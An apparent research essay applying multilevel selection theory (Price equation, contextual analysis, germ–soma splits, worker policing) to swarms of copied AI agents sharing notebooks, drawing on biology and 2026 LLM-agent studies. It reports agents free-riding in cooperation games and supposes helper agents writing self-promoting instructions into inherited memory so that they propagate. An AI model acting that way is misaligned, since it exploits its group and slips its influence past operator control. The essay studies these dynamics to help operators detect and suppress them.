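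Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, explains why the within-collective term needs to be close to zero, not just smaller than the between-collective term. Groups will look designed for their own success only if something such as clonality or repressed competition almost abolishes selection inside them. Otherwise selection can favour traits that harm the group.

The within-collective term is also a product of two parts, the effect of the habit on an agent's copies (here −0.5) and the variance of the habit inside a collective (here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). Suppressing competition means reducing either part, so that members stop differing or their differences stop affecting who gets copied.

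Relatedness gives the same result. It is the difference between how common a habit is in the groups of agents that have it and in the groups of agents that don't. In the example, a contributor belongs to a collective with an average of 68% contributors, and any other agent to one with 32%, so relatedness is 0.36. Contributors gain overall because the benefit of 2 multiplied by 0.36 is 0.72, which is more than the 0.5 they lose by contributing. The forks have identical weights, but their relatedness is well below 1 because it depends on the habit, which varies among them. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* links relatedness to the two terms by explaining that when similar individuals group together, each group becomes more uniform, so selection has less variation to act on inside it.

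### When the two terms mislead

As in the example of the giraffes sorted on paper, a positive between-collective term doesn't prove that anything about the collective caused its success. Suppose the notebooks are useless, and a skilled agent leaves two copies while any other agent leaves one. If 80% of A's members and 20% of B's are skilled, A's members average 1.8 copies and B's average 1.2. The between-collective term is then 0.09, even though every agent would have done just as well alone.

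Contextual analysis avoids this error by modeling each agent's number of copies as depending on both the agent's own trait and the average trait of its collective, and counting only the effect of the average as collective selection. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* uses it to study aggressive mating, with each male's own aggression and the average aggression of the males around him as the two causes. The paper uses this method because the Price method can count a by-product of individual selection as group selection.

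| Example | Method | Collective part | Individual part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Price | 0.135 | −0.080 | 0.055 |
| Contributors | Contextual analysis | 0.180 | −0.125 | 0.055 |
| Skilled agents, useless notebook | Price | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Skilled agents, useless notebook | Contextual analysis | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Contextual analysis has its own weakness, which is that it can find an effect of the collective when there is no selection between collectives. Suppose the operator gives each collective exactly 100 places in the next round, and a skilled agent wins twice as many places as an unskilled neighbour. Neither collective can outgrow the other, so there is no selection between them. But a skilled agent leaves 1.11 copies in A, where most of its rivals are also skilled, and 1.67 in B. Contextual analysis counts this difference as an effect of the collective.

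*Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (Thies and Watson, 2021) traces the disagreement to different assumptions about causes. The Price method treats a trait's individual effect as success relative to neighbours, while contextual analysis treats it as a fixed effect that doesn't depend on neighbours. Statistics alone can't show which assumption is right in a given case, so Thies and Watson call for experimental intervention. With agents, an investigator could vary how many neighbours test their notes while giving every collective the same notebook. If an agent leaves more copies when its neighbours do the work of testing, the agents are competing for places. If its number of copies doesn't change, the fixed effect is the better assumption.

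Biologists still disagree about which method measures group selection. Gardner objects that contextual analysis treats the single organism as the thing selected, so it doesn't measure group selection in the traditional sense. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies and argue that the algebra can't identify the level of selection unless its assumptions match the process at work. For a swarm, the dispute matters less as suppression becomes more complete. When every member of a collective gets the same number of copies, both methods give a collective part of 0.135 and an individual part of zero.

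Both methods fail if the investigator counts the wrong copies. An agent that starts 50 helpers gains nothing in evolutionary terms if all 50 stop when the task ends. Gardner recommends weighting offspring by their expected contribution to distant generations, so these helpers would count for almost nothing. Luck can also be mistaken for selection. Contributors who happen to get easy customers may be copied more often for reasons unrelated to contributing, so the investigator should compare agents that do the same kind of work.

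### How organisms suppress competition

Most animals start from a single cell. This bottleneck leaves the cells of a body with little to compete over, as Watson, Mills and colleagues explain in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015). The effect wears off as the body grows, because every round of cell division can add mutations, including those that cause cancer.

For agents, the counterpart is to found each collective from one fork, which also affects heredity. If this works, the variance of every inherited habit should be close to zero just after founding. The investigator should measure how quickly variance returns. A collective that stays nearly uniform for 50 rounds before it founds a daughter has little internal selection. One that returns to its old mix after two rounds has gained almost nothing from starting with one fork.

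Fair meiosis limits competition among genes. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives both versions of a gene an equal chance of getting into each one. Some genes, known as meiotic drive genes, get into more than half. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* counts meiotic drive among the conflicts that had to be resolved in earlier transitions before animals could evolve.

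An operator can imitate this fairness by giving every agent equal compute and drawing lots to decide which ones to copy. Suppose 20 of a collective's 100 agents neglect their notes, and the operator draws ten agents to copy each round. On average, two of the ten should be neglectful agents. If six are, round after round, something other than the lottery is affecting who gets copied. Equal compute alone isn't enough if an agent can use its share to start forks.

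Many animals also set aside their reproductive cells early in development, so a mutation that later helps a skin cell multiply cannot reach the eggs or sperm. According to one hypothesis in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, natural selection favoured this separation as bodies grew larger, because a cell line with fewer mutations stays more closely related to the rest of the body than the other lines are to one another.

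Central control of copying can do the same job for agents. The operator saves a founding agent before work begins and starts every new collective from that saved version, whatever the working agents become later. To test this, the investigator looks for habits that arose during work and checks whether they turn up in daughter collectives. They shouldn't, unless they travelled through the notebook. (Whether the saved founders amount to a true germ line is part of the test of division of labour.)

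### Policing

Some insect colonies suppress competition by force. A honeybee worker can't mate, but it can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. When the queen has mated only once, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to its own sons, 0.375 to another worker's sons and 0.25 to the queen's sons, so it has no genetic reason to prefer the queen's sons to other workers' sons.

Multiple mating changes this. If a queen has mated with ten males that father equal numbers of workers, most workers are half-sisters. A worker's average relatedness to another worker's sons then drops to 0.15, while its relatedness to the queen's sons is still 0.25. Each worker does better when other workers' eggs fail, although it would gain most by laying its own. This favours worker policing, in which workers eat one another's eggs.

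The closest counterpart for agents is a review step in which other agents or a central checker can reject a note before it enters the shared memory. An investigator can measure how well this works with harmless test notes. If reviewers reject 95 of 100 notes that claim credit for another agent's work, but only 2 of 100 ordinary notes, the review catches the offence without blocking much useful writing. The evidence would be stronger if agents also tried to write fewer such notes over time, and if the agents that still wrote them were copied no more often than the others.

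Policing also has to help the group more than it harms it. The biologist Steven Frank modeled this problem in 1995. In the model's simplest form, members of a group compete for shares of a common resource and damage it by grabbing. An individual's success is its own level of grabbing divided by the group's average, multiplied by 1 minus that average. Evolution settles at an average of 1 − *r*, where *r* is relatedness. With the relatedness of 0.36 from the two collectives, grabbing would settle at 0.64, and the group would achieve only 36% of its possible success.

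Frank then let individuals give up some of their own success to make the shares more equal. This policing can spread even if no one polices at first, provided that complete policing would take less than 1 − *r* of an individual's success, where *r* is relatedness. The limit is 0.64 at a relatedness of 0.36, but only 0.05 in a near-clone with a relatedness of 0.95, because there is little grabbing left to prevent. In a swarm that uses 10% of each agent's compute for review, the model predicts that review could spread by itself only if relatedness is below 0.9. An operator can impose review anyway. In either case, review is working if making it stricter reduces grabbing and raises the collective's total output by enough to outweigh the resources that review uses.

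Biologists disagree about how much policing matters to a transition. Jacobus Boomsma argues that policing had almost no part in the origin of insect colonies, because under lifelong monogamy workers lose nothing genetically by raising siblings, and that it evolved only after workers had committed to their role. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* replies that workers in early colonies could still have competed to replace the queen. This disagreement is a reason to judge a swarm by its within-collective term instead of by the presence of reviewers, since uniform forks may need few reviewers.

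### What shared memory removes and what it adds

A shared notebook can turn differences among agents into differences among collectives by making the members of each collective more alike. Suppose A's notebook contains an instruction to test every note, B's contains an instruction not to, and all the agents comply. Every agent in A is now a contributor and leaves 2.5 copies, while B has no contributors and each of its agents leaves one copy. The within-collective term is zero, the between-collective term is 0.375, and the proportion of contributors rises from 0.500 to 0.714 in one round.

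The investigator can restart all the agents with fresh contexts and the same notebook to see which differences among them remain. Differences that disappear came from the private contexts, and selection could have acted on them if copies inherited those contexts.

But agents that don't maintain a shared notebook also benefit from it. In the example, every member gains 2*p* copies, while only contributors lose the 0.5. This free-riding counts as within-collective selection only if it leads to more copies of the agent that pass the habit on. An idle fork that the operator never copies wastes compute but gains no evolutionary advantage.

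Notes can also form a Darwinian population, below the level of the agents, because they vary, agents copy them, and some leave more copies than others. Suppose agents read each copy of a note ten times a day, and recopy a careful explanation after one reading in ten and a catchy slogan after one in five. The explanation's copies then double daily and the slogan's triple. After five days, one copy of the explanation has become 32 and one copy of the slogan 243, whether or not the slogan helps anyone.

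Small public wikis hold a natural record of such copying, because AI agents under test used them in May and June 2026 to leave answers for one another. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied 1,201 usernames that wrote on pages about the test questions. Most agents lasted only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so information could pass from one batch to the next only through the wikis.

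The agents mostly copied the choices they could see in the list of recent edits. A page that filled a fifth of the list's last 100 lines had about a one-in-five chance of being chosen next. This chance rose eightfold as a page went from one visible line to ten, when compared among pages with similar numbers of past writers. Having 50 past writers instead of a few made no difference among pages with similar visibility.

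Wording followed a similar rule. If a share *s* of the examples on a page use one of two forms, the chance that a new writer uses that form is *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *s*, where *a* is the rate at which agents write that form out of habit and *b* is the rate for the other form. For example, some agents wrote "R4" for the fourth round of a test and others wrote "#4". With habit rates of 5% for "R4" and 4% for "#4", an agent on a page where 80% of the examples were "R4" would write "R4" about 78% of the time. Habit rates were low for terms invented on the wiki, so the form that came first tended to prevail.

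De Marzo and colleagues reproduced most of these patterns with models that had no measure of quality or usefulness. This supports the idea that entries can spread without helping the group, but it is weaker evidence that entries evolve to be selfish. An entry that spreads because it appeared at the right moment does so through luck, not through a trait it can pass on. The study measured page choice, names and wording, but did not test whether false answers spread faster than true ones. If agents copy answers in the same way, an early error could spread as easily as a correct answer.

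Other systems put stronger pressure on entries. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents a shared text store whose contents decay. Text lasts only if agents keep renewing it, so text that prompts them to renew it has an advantage. In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) treat the rules for managing shared memory as a form of breeding. On this view, a reviewer who decides which notes survive is selecting among notes, much as an operator selects among agents by deciding which to copy.

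A notebook entry that multiplies inside the notebook could resemble a transposon, a stretch of DNA that copies itself to new places in the genome and can spread even if it harms the body that carries it. When a collective founds a daughter from a digest of the notebook, an entry could also resemble a meiotic drive gene, which gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm. If 200 of 10,000 entries go into the digest, each has a 2% chance on average, but an entry that merely sounds important may get in every time.

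Gardner argues that an ordinary tumour doesn't undergo selection in the strict sense, because its lineage dies with the body. A transmissible cancer, such as the Tasmanian devils' facial tumours, can outlive its hosts and is better described as a separate parasite. Similarly, an entry that clutters a collective's notebook disappears when that collective shuts down, unless agents carry it to other notebooks, in which case it can survive the failure of every collective it harms.

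To find out whether entries in the shared memory are evolving at the collective's expense, an investigator needs to measure how often agents recopy each entry and how much the collective's score changes when a duplicate collective runs without it. If the most copied entries are also the most useful, selection among entries is helping the collective. If copying is unrelated to usefulness, or the most copied entries lower the score, competition has moved from the agents to the entries, and copying all agents equally won't stop it.

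### Free-riding in groups of language models

Experiments show that agents can learn from their own notes to free-ride. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) includes a game in which five agents collect apples beside a river. Cleaning the river makes apples grow for everyone but earns the cleaner nothing directly. Most agents cleaned at first, but fewer did so over successive trials. After a good trial, some wrote in their notes that they could rely on others to clean while they harvested. Each agent saw only its own apples, so it could easily credit the harvest to its own picking.

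If those agents had shared a notebook, one such note could have led all five to stop cleaning. Free-riding would then be a trait of the whole collective and give no member an advantage over another, but collectives with that note would do worse than those without it.

Generous partners can lead other agents to contribute less. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested groups that had to fill a common pool to a target. Most models contributed less as the number of seats held by a generous model, Grok 4.20, rose from one to five. Two of them stopped once the pool was full, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start. Qwen3-235B did not reduce its contributions beside generous partners, so not all language models respond this way.

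Using more agents or more capable models doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that newer models tended to produce worse results for the group when agents put their own gain first, and that larger populations were more likely to settle into a poor outcome.

However, agents can cooperate poorly without competing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents that were told to help each other, lost nothing by helping and gained nothing by withholding help. Across eight models, capability still didn't predict cooperation, and OpenAI's o3 scored only 17%. A swarm whose members fail to share useful notes may therefore have a coordination problem and still pass the test of suppressed competition.

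### Punishment and norms

Policing by the agents themselves has had mixed results. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents spend their own resources on sanctions and found that models trained to reason step by step tended to free-ride. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that costly punishment, which raises contributions among groups of people, lowered them in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. Contributions fell most in the models that punished most, and the two models whose contributions didn't change never used it.

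The same study found that without punishment, contributions did not decline over time, unlike the cleaning in *OpenSocialJax*. The games differ in many ways, and the difference in what agents record between trials may matter. Free-riding is therefore best measured in each swarm, under the memory arrangement it uses.

Punishing one agent may also teach the others little. In *NormGym* (2026), agents had to work out a community's unfamiliar norms by interacting with its members. They learned from their own violations but not from watching others break or follow the rules, and training barely improved this. In a collective of 100 forks with separate contexts, a penalty for one fork might leave the other 99 unchanged. Writing the rule in the notebook could reach them all. The reported failure concerns learning from others' behaviour, not from written instructions.

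Outside enforcement avoids some of these difficulties. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents share a lake whose fish can run out, and an agent that breaks the written rules may lose its right to fish. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* compares several ways of supporting cooperation and finds that contracts and mediation work best, that reputation works less well, and that evolutionary pressure makes several of the mechanisms more effective.

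In most of these games the agents earn points rather than copies of themselves. To test directly whether competition is suppressed, an operator could run the two collectives twice from the same starting state, once copying agents according to their individual scores and once giving every member of a collective equal copies. If the costs and benefits match the example, contributors should reach about 53% of all agents when copying follows individual scores and 58% when it is equal. With only 200 agents, chance could easily hide a gap of five percentage points, so the operator would need to repeat both runs many times.

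## Telling reproductive division of labour from ordinary role assignment

Members of a collective can reproduce very unequally without competing. Suppose an operator picks one of 100 identical forks by lot, founds every daughter collective from it and deletes the other 99. The choice is random, so no inherited habit helps the chosen fork and there is no selection among the forks. Similarly, the cells that become an animal's eggs carry the same genes as those that become its skin, but only the egg cells found the next generation. Biologists call this a reproductive division of labour between the germ, which includes the egg cells, and the soma, which works and leaves no descendants. This division is much rarer than a division of tasks, and more informative about whether a group has become an individual.

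### Roles without founders

Accountants, engineers and managers in a firm rely heavily on one another's work. But their roles don't determine who has children or who starts the next firm, since an accountant or an engineer can do both.

Some agent collectives are organised like a firm. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a system with eight roles. Quality-assurance and performance agents find problems, and implementation, architecture and continuous-integration agents fix them. Review and merge agents check the changes, and a manager assigns tasks through a shared board. None of these roles includes creating a second factory. An owner who wanted one would copy all eight agents or write out the role list again.

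Roles that nobody assigned are better evidence than assigned ones that a collective organises itself. Such roles appeared in SwarmWorld, a simulation that Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler released in August 2026. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), hundreds of agents that started out identical saw only their own surroundings, where they built devices and wrote programs to control them. They became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators, and changed roles as the society's technology matured.

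The researchers compared these societies with the best result from many separate attempts by isolated agents. The societies produced a wider and more resilient range of devices, but isolated agents remained competitive for the single strongest device. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes the paper's description of this result as a "bounded form of swarm advantage". Interaction helped most when success depended on building and maintaining many technologies. Many separate attempts can be enough to produce one outstanding design. If each of 100 isolated agents has a 2% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%.

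This limit may not hold for every search. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports that a swarm looking for improvements to an exotic state of matter outperformed isolated agents with the same brief, quota and tools. Luck also matters in such comparisons. In one campaign, one of the two isolated agents reached 11.52 on the main measure, while the other stayed at 1.00, the value for finding nothing convincing.

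All four SwarmWorld roles describe work, and none determines which agents leave copies. The closest thing to a line of descent was in the devices, where agents read and reran control programs others had left. Selection on whole teams can also produce roles without any members specialising as founders. In *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, simulated robots evolved to split a foraging job into subtasks when the researchers selected only for team performance.

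A split between founders and workers has a stronger effect on selection. As Chase (2014) explains in *A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?*, this split separates the fitness of individual cells from that of the whole organism, so a skin cell's genes can spread only if the body reproduces.

### When a group gains by splitting the work

Michod (2006), in *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, asks when a group of cells does better with specialists. Each cell contributes *b* to the group's reproduction and *v* to its upkeep, which includes anything that keeps the group alive. The group's fitness is the average of *b* multiplied by the average of *v*, so a group with no reproduction or no upkeep has zero fitness.

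Suppose a group has two members, and each puts a share *x* of its effort into upkeep and the rest into reproduction. Two generalists each choose *x* = 0.5, while two specialists choose 0 and 1. The better arrangement depends on how much each extra unit of effort yields.

| Returns on effort | *b* | *v* | Fitness with two generalists | Fitness with two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | (1 − *x*)² | *x*² | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
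| Constant | 1 − *x* | *x* | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Diminishing | √(1 − *x*) | √*x* | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With increasing returns, half the effort yields a quarter of the result, so two generalists average 0.25 on each task, for a product of 0.0625. Two specialists each contribute 1 to a different task and 0 to the other, so they average 0.5 on each, for a product of 0.25. With diminishing returns, half the effort yields about 71% of the result, so the generalists do better.

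Each specialist's fitness alone would be 1 × 0 = 0, but the pair's fitness is 0.25. Michod calls this gain the covariance effect, because group fitness equals the members' average fitness minus the covariance of *b* and *v*. The covariance here is 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, so subtracting it raises the group's fitness from 0 to 0.25. Founders and workers are both altruists in this model, since each gives up something it would need to live alone.

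Michod also simulated 10,000 cells in groups of six, starting with random levels of effort. With increasing returns, the cells specialised completely within 100 generations. Cells living alone evolved a compromise with a fitness of 0.092, about half that of the groups. With constant or diminishing returns, specialists did not evolve.

The simulation formed new groups from cells drawn at random from earlier groups, which made specialisation harder in small groups. If half the cells are of each type, half of all pairs contain only one type and fail, compared with one in 32 groups of six.

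### From *Chlamydomonas* to *Volvox*

Michod's model draws on the volvocine green algae, a family of pond algae that swim with whip-like flagella. Most multicellular lineages have lost the intermediate forms between themselves and their single-celled ancestors. But *Genome sequencing of the multicellular alga Astrephomene provides insights into convergent evolution* points out that living volvocine species still show many of these stages.

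| Example | Number of cells | Division between germ and soma |
|---|---|---|
| *Chlamydomonas* | 1 | None |
| *Gonium* and *Eudorina* | 8–32 | None |
| *Pleodorina* | 64–128 | Incomplete |
| *Volvox* | 500–50,000 | Complete in some species |

Volvocine cells can't divide while they have flagella, so a cell can't swim and reproduce at the same time. A colony can do both if some cells swim while others reproduce.

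Close kinship isn't enough to produce this split. Every colony in the table grows from one cell, so even the small colonies without a germ line are clones. Michod (2007), in *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life*, attributes the difference to the cost of reproduction, which rises with colony size and shifts the trade-off from diminishing to increasing returns. By the same reasoning, identical weights alone don't give forks a reason to split into founders and workers.

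Specialists also need a way to develop from the same genes. In *Volvox carteri*, one group of genes makes some cells divide into large and small daughters. A gene called *regA* then blocks reproduction in the small cells, and *lag* genes block body functions in the large ones. *Rapid Transition towards the Division of Labor via Evolution of Developmental Plasticity* (Gavrilets, 2010) models genes that suppress either reproduction or body functions according to a cell's surroundings. In the model, complete division of labour evolved when the trade-off between the two functions was strong, mutations were frequent and this flexibility reduced fitness only slightly.

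Colony size made no real difference in Gavrilets's model, despite the pattern in living algae. Gavrilets suggests that size matters for reasons the model left out. For example, a large colony has inner cells that contribute less to swimming, so the colony loses less swimming ability when those cells lose their flagella.

An experiment with the alga *Chlamydomonas* supports the role of increasing returns. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* exposed ten lines of the alga to a small predator. After about 500 generations, some of the algae grew in groups, and their trade-off between survival and reproduction was convex, the shape that favours specialists. The condition for a germ line can therefore evolve quickly, but the experiment didn't show that a germ line will follow.

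### Digital organisms with roles but no germ line

Heather Goldsby and colleagues studied both kinds of division of labour in Avida, a system in which self-copying computer programs mutate and compete for space. In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality* (Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2012), programs lost time when they switched tasks, and groups evolved a division of labour. The programs coordinated by sending messages, arranging themselves in space and passing partly finished work to one another. When switching took a lot of time, many programs could no longer do the tasks alone.

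*Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* found that the same penalty for switching tasks could lead to specialists in simulated insect colonies, although specialists sometimes evolved without it. *Task switching is associated with temporal delays in Temnothorax rugatulus ants* provides some evidence of this penalty in nature, since it links switching to lost time in real workers.

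A second Avida study, *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014), set the interests of the group against those of its members. It used 400 groups of up to 25 programs. Each program could earn a reward for one of five tasks. The hardest task made it run four times as fast, while the two easiest doubled its speed, so a program could multiply faster than its neighbours by doing the hardest task. But the researchers also regularly held tournaments among five randomly chosen groups and copied the group that performed the most kinds of task.

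The table shows the average number of task types per group over 30 runs of each version. Unless otherwise noted, the researchers copied whole groups, and programs stayed in the group where they began.

| Version of the experiment | Kinds of task performed, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Unequal rewards, no tournaments | 0.77 |
| Equal rewards, no tournaments | 0.89 |
| Equal rewards, with tournaments | 4.46 |
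| Unequal rewards, with tournaments | 4.51 |
| As above, but 5% of offspring move to another group | 2.99 |
| As above, but 20% of offspring move to another group | 2.05 |
| No movement, but one program founds each new group | 3.02 |
| No movement, but five programs found each new group | 4.43 |

Selection among groups produced the division of labour, and a little movement between groups undid much of it. But none of these groups had a germ line, because any program could reproduce inside its group. An investigator who found several well-coordinated roles in a swarm could reasonably suspect that someone had selected whole swarms, but couldn't infer that the swarm had separate founders and workers.

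The results for single founders also affect how an operator should copy a swarm. Founding a daughter swarm from one agent limits competition but may also lose the roles. The programs partly avoided this by passing a stored number from parent to offspring, which helped the offspring choose a role. Disabling that number lowered the average from 4.50 to 3.20 kinds of task. A founding agent could similarly pass on a page of notes describing each role.

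About a third of the groups in the main version of the experiment contained several distinct lineages that did different work. These lineages reproduced at roughly equal rates, even though some earned much more than others. After the tournaments stopped, more than 85% of the programs evolved away from that restraint. Equal reproduction among specialists can therefore depend on continued selection of the whole group.

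### How dirty work produced a soma

The third study, *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014), did produce founders and workers. It tested the idea that a germ line evolves because useful work damages the information an organism needs to pass on. In real cells, for instance, producing energy releases chemicals that can damage DNA.

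The experiment had 400 digital bodies, each with up to 25 cells, and each cell was a small program. Cells gathered resources for the body by performing nine logical functions. One function was harmless, but performing any of the other eight could change instructions in the cell's program. Once a body had gathered 500 units of resources, the system picked one eligible cell at random to found a new body, which replaced an existing one. A cell could execute an instruction that made itself and its descendants in that body ineligible to found new bodies.

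The researchers varied the amount of damage and ran each version 30 times. When work was harmless, few cells gave up reproduction. When each function a cell performed caused damage at a rate of 0.00075 per instruction, 71.6% of cells gave up reproduction, and they performed 99% of the damaging work. The average worker cell performed about 64 damaging functions, compared with fewer than one for the average founder cell. At damage rates ten and a hundred times higher, cells that gave up reproduction became less common again.

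These results make sense for a program of 100 instructions. At the middle rate, performing 64 functions would change about five instructions on average, which might ruin a founder but leave a worker useful for some time. At a rate of 0.075, performing just one function would change seven or eight instructions, which would probably do a cell too much damage for the work to be worth starting.

The split between reproductive and non-reproductive cells evolved in two steps. First, some cells, which Goldsby and colleagues call pseudo-soma, did most of the damaging work but could still found new bodies. Later, the pseudo-soma lost that ability and became true soma. To test whether the first step mattered, the researchers spread the damage evenly over all cells that could found new bodies, so that no cell could avoid damage by leaving the work to others. Only 6.4% of cells then gave up reproduction.

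A worker cell could cheat by staying eligible to be picked as a founder. Such cells spread at first when the researchers added them, but eventually died out because bodies founded from damaged cells did worse. A soma also let bodies do work that was usually too dangerous without one. In a harsher version of the experiment, 24 of the 27 runs that evolved a soma performed the most damaging function, compared with 3 of 30 runs in which cells couldn't give up reproduction.

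### What agents would gain from a split

The trade-off behind these models may not exist in a swarm. An alga has to stop swimming to reproduce, but an operator can copy 100 agents without interrupting any of them. If the operator does all the copying, the agents do no work to reproduce, so they gain nothing from having some agents specialise in reproduction.

A trade-off can appear if founding a daughter takes preparation, such as writing a digest of the notebook. Suppose an agent can process 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a session. It must read 40,000 tokens of background before doing useful work, and a different 40,000 before writing a digest. A generalist that does both has 20,000 left, or 10,000 for each job. A specialist has 60,000 for one job. In thousands of tokens per agent, two generalists score 10 × 10 = 100 in Michod's model and two specialists score 30 × 30 = 900.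 If neither job needed background reading, both pairs would score 50 × 50 = 2,500. Background reading can therefore create the increasing returns that favour a split.

Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* also describes a limit on context. Its orchestrator, or lead agent, creates workers with small contexts because rereading a long one uses many tokens. Suppose a job has ten independent parts that each add 10,000 tokens, and an agent rereads its whole context after each part. One agent doing the whole job would read 10,000 tokens, then 20,000, and so on up to 100,000, for a total of 550,000. Ten workers doing one part each would read 100,000 in total. This is a reason to use short-lived workers, but it doesn't determine whether the operator will later copy one of them.

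One lead can also serve a whole swarm, because a single digest can be used to found any number of daughters. If one lead is enough for full reproduction, a swarm of one lead and 99 helpers scores 1 × 0.99 = 0.99. If founding depended on the members' average effort, as in Michod's simplest model, the same swarm would score only 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The best split for agents therefore probably has few founders and many workers.

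Work can damage an agent too, by filling its context with mistakes and abandoned plans. Suppose each task has a 1% chance of leaving a lasting false belief. After 60 tasks, a worker has a 45% chance of holding at least one, compared with 1% for a lead that has done only one task. Every agent forked from the worker would inherit its errors. But an operator can clear a context or restore an earlier save, whereas a cell can't easily undo years of mutations. The more easily the operator can do this, the less a collective gains from keeping a separate founder free of errors.

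How easily an agent can change roles also matters. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a billing specialist is essentially a name and two sentences of instructions, so editing those sentences would turn it into a different specialist. Changing roles is harder in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), which trained three versions of one small model, one to search the web, one to open pages and one to find text in them. Turning the searcher into a finder would require more training.

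Easy role changes can hinder or help specialisation, depending on when they happen. If agents can switch tasks during work without penalty, a collective gains less from permanent specialists, as the first Avida study suggests. But in Gavrilets's model, a split evolved more easily when cells with the same genes could develop into either type with little penalty. A swarm would have both conditions for a lasting split if its forks could take a role easily at the start but lost a lot of context by changing it later.

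### Finding the germ and soma in a swarm

The lead agent and the notebook are the most likely germ line in a swarm, if the operator copies both into each daughter collective. The soma would be the helpers that the lead starts for particular jobs and the operator then discards. Siphonophores have a similar split between reproductive zooids and swimming bells.

The dirty-work study counted a cell as somatic only if it couldn't found a new body and did a disproportionate share of the damaging work. An investigator can apply the same criteria to agents. Suppose a collective has 5 leads and 95 helpers, and the average helper completes 40 tasks a month while the average lead completes one. Over a year, the collective produces ten daughter collectives, all founded by leads. If all 100 agents had been equally likely to found each daughter, the chance of this would be about one in ten trillion, so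 a rule or mechanism is clearly behind the pattern.

The investigator then needs to know whether a helper could become a founder. If the operator sometimes promotes a helper that has done well, the helpers are closer to pseudo-soma, and a habit that gets helpers promoted can spread. Similarly, *Volvox carteri* sets its reproductive cells aside early, while in *Volvox aureus* they develop late and can come from body cells.

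An operator may found every daughter collective from an agent saved before work began. That agent counts as a germ line only if each collective has its own saved founder or notebook and passes on what distinguishes it from other collectives. A template that every collective in the company shares doesn't qualify. If the saved agent never changes but the notebook does, most of the germ line is in the notebook.

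Discarding a helper doesn't remove its weights from the next generation, because the lead has the same ones. Similarly, when body cells die, copies of their genes survive through the eggs or sperm. But the helper's private context disappears, including anything it learned and didn't write down.

### When helpers write to the inherited notebook

Unlike body cells, helpers can often change what the next generation inherits, because they can write to the notebook that daughters receive. A useful discovery can reach daughters directly this way, but so can a mistake. Suppose 95 helpers each write five notes a day for 20 days, and 1% of the notes are false. The notebook gains 9,500 notes, of which 95 are false, and a random digest of 200 of these notes would include two false ones on average. Keeping the lead away from the work doesn't prevent helpers from passing on their mistakes through the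 notebook.

Checking notes before they enter the notebook restores part of the barrier and is a form of policing. In *Instant Software Factories*, changes to user-installed software normally need passing tests, an independent review and a person's approval. An operator could apply similar rules to notes, or let only the lead write the digest.

An investigator can adapt the controls in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) to find out how much the helpers contribute to heredity. That study gave two agents complementary halves of a calculation and gave two others tasks they could finish alone. Agents with a shared store coordinated through it, though they had not been told to collaborate or that the store was shared. One control gave each agent a private store, and another removed the store.

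For a swarm, the investigator would run copies of one collective under three rules, with the helpers reading the shared notebook and reporting to the lead as usual in each. The investigator would then found daughters from the lead and the shared notebook and compare their scores, which might look like this:

| Where helpers can write | Average score of daughters |
|---|---|
| The shared notebook | 82 |
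| Private notebooks, deleted with the helpers | 71 |
| Nowhere | 70 |

Letting helpers write to the shared notebook adds 11 points to the daughters' scores. Private notebooks add only one point, so the larger gain doesn't come merely from having somewhere to keep notes. These helpers leave no copies of themselves, but they shape the next generation far more than a body cell does. If letting them write to the shared notebook had not changed the daughters' scores, their notes would have had no measurable effect on heredity, and the helpers would be much more like ordinary body cells.

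An 11-point gain doesn't show that the helpers are competing. A note that the test server is slow on Mondays benefits the daughter collective without favouring any particular kind of helper. But a helper could write down its own instructions and recommend that future leads start more helpers with them. If the leads do, that helper has descendants through the notebook, even though the operator deleted it without copying it.

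An investigator can check whether helpers reproduce through their notes by tracing the instructions given to helpers in daughter collectives back to the notes they came from. A stronger test would give half the helpers one harmless habit and the other half another, such as two ways of naming files, and count how many helpers in later generations have each. If one habit keeps spreading because helpers with it recommend themselves, and collectives that have it score no better, selection is acting among the helpers. The operator would then need to restrict what helpers can write before treating them as soma.

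## Testing whether the members depend on the collective

Members depend on the collective to the extent that they can't work or multiply outside it. We can't infer this from which members found new collectives, because an agent that never founds one may still be able to work alone, and a lead agent that founds all of them may be unable to function without its helpers.

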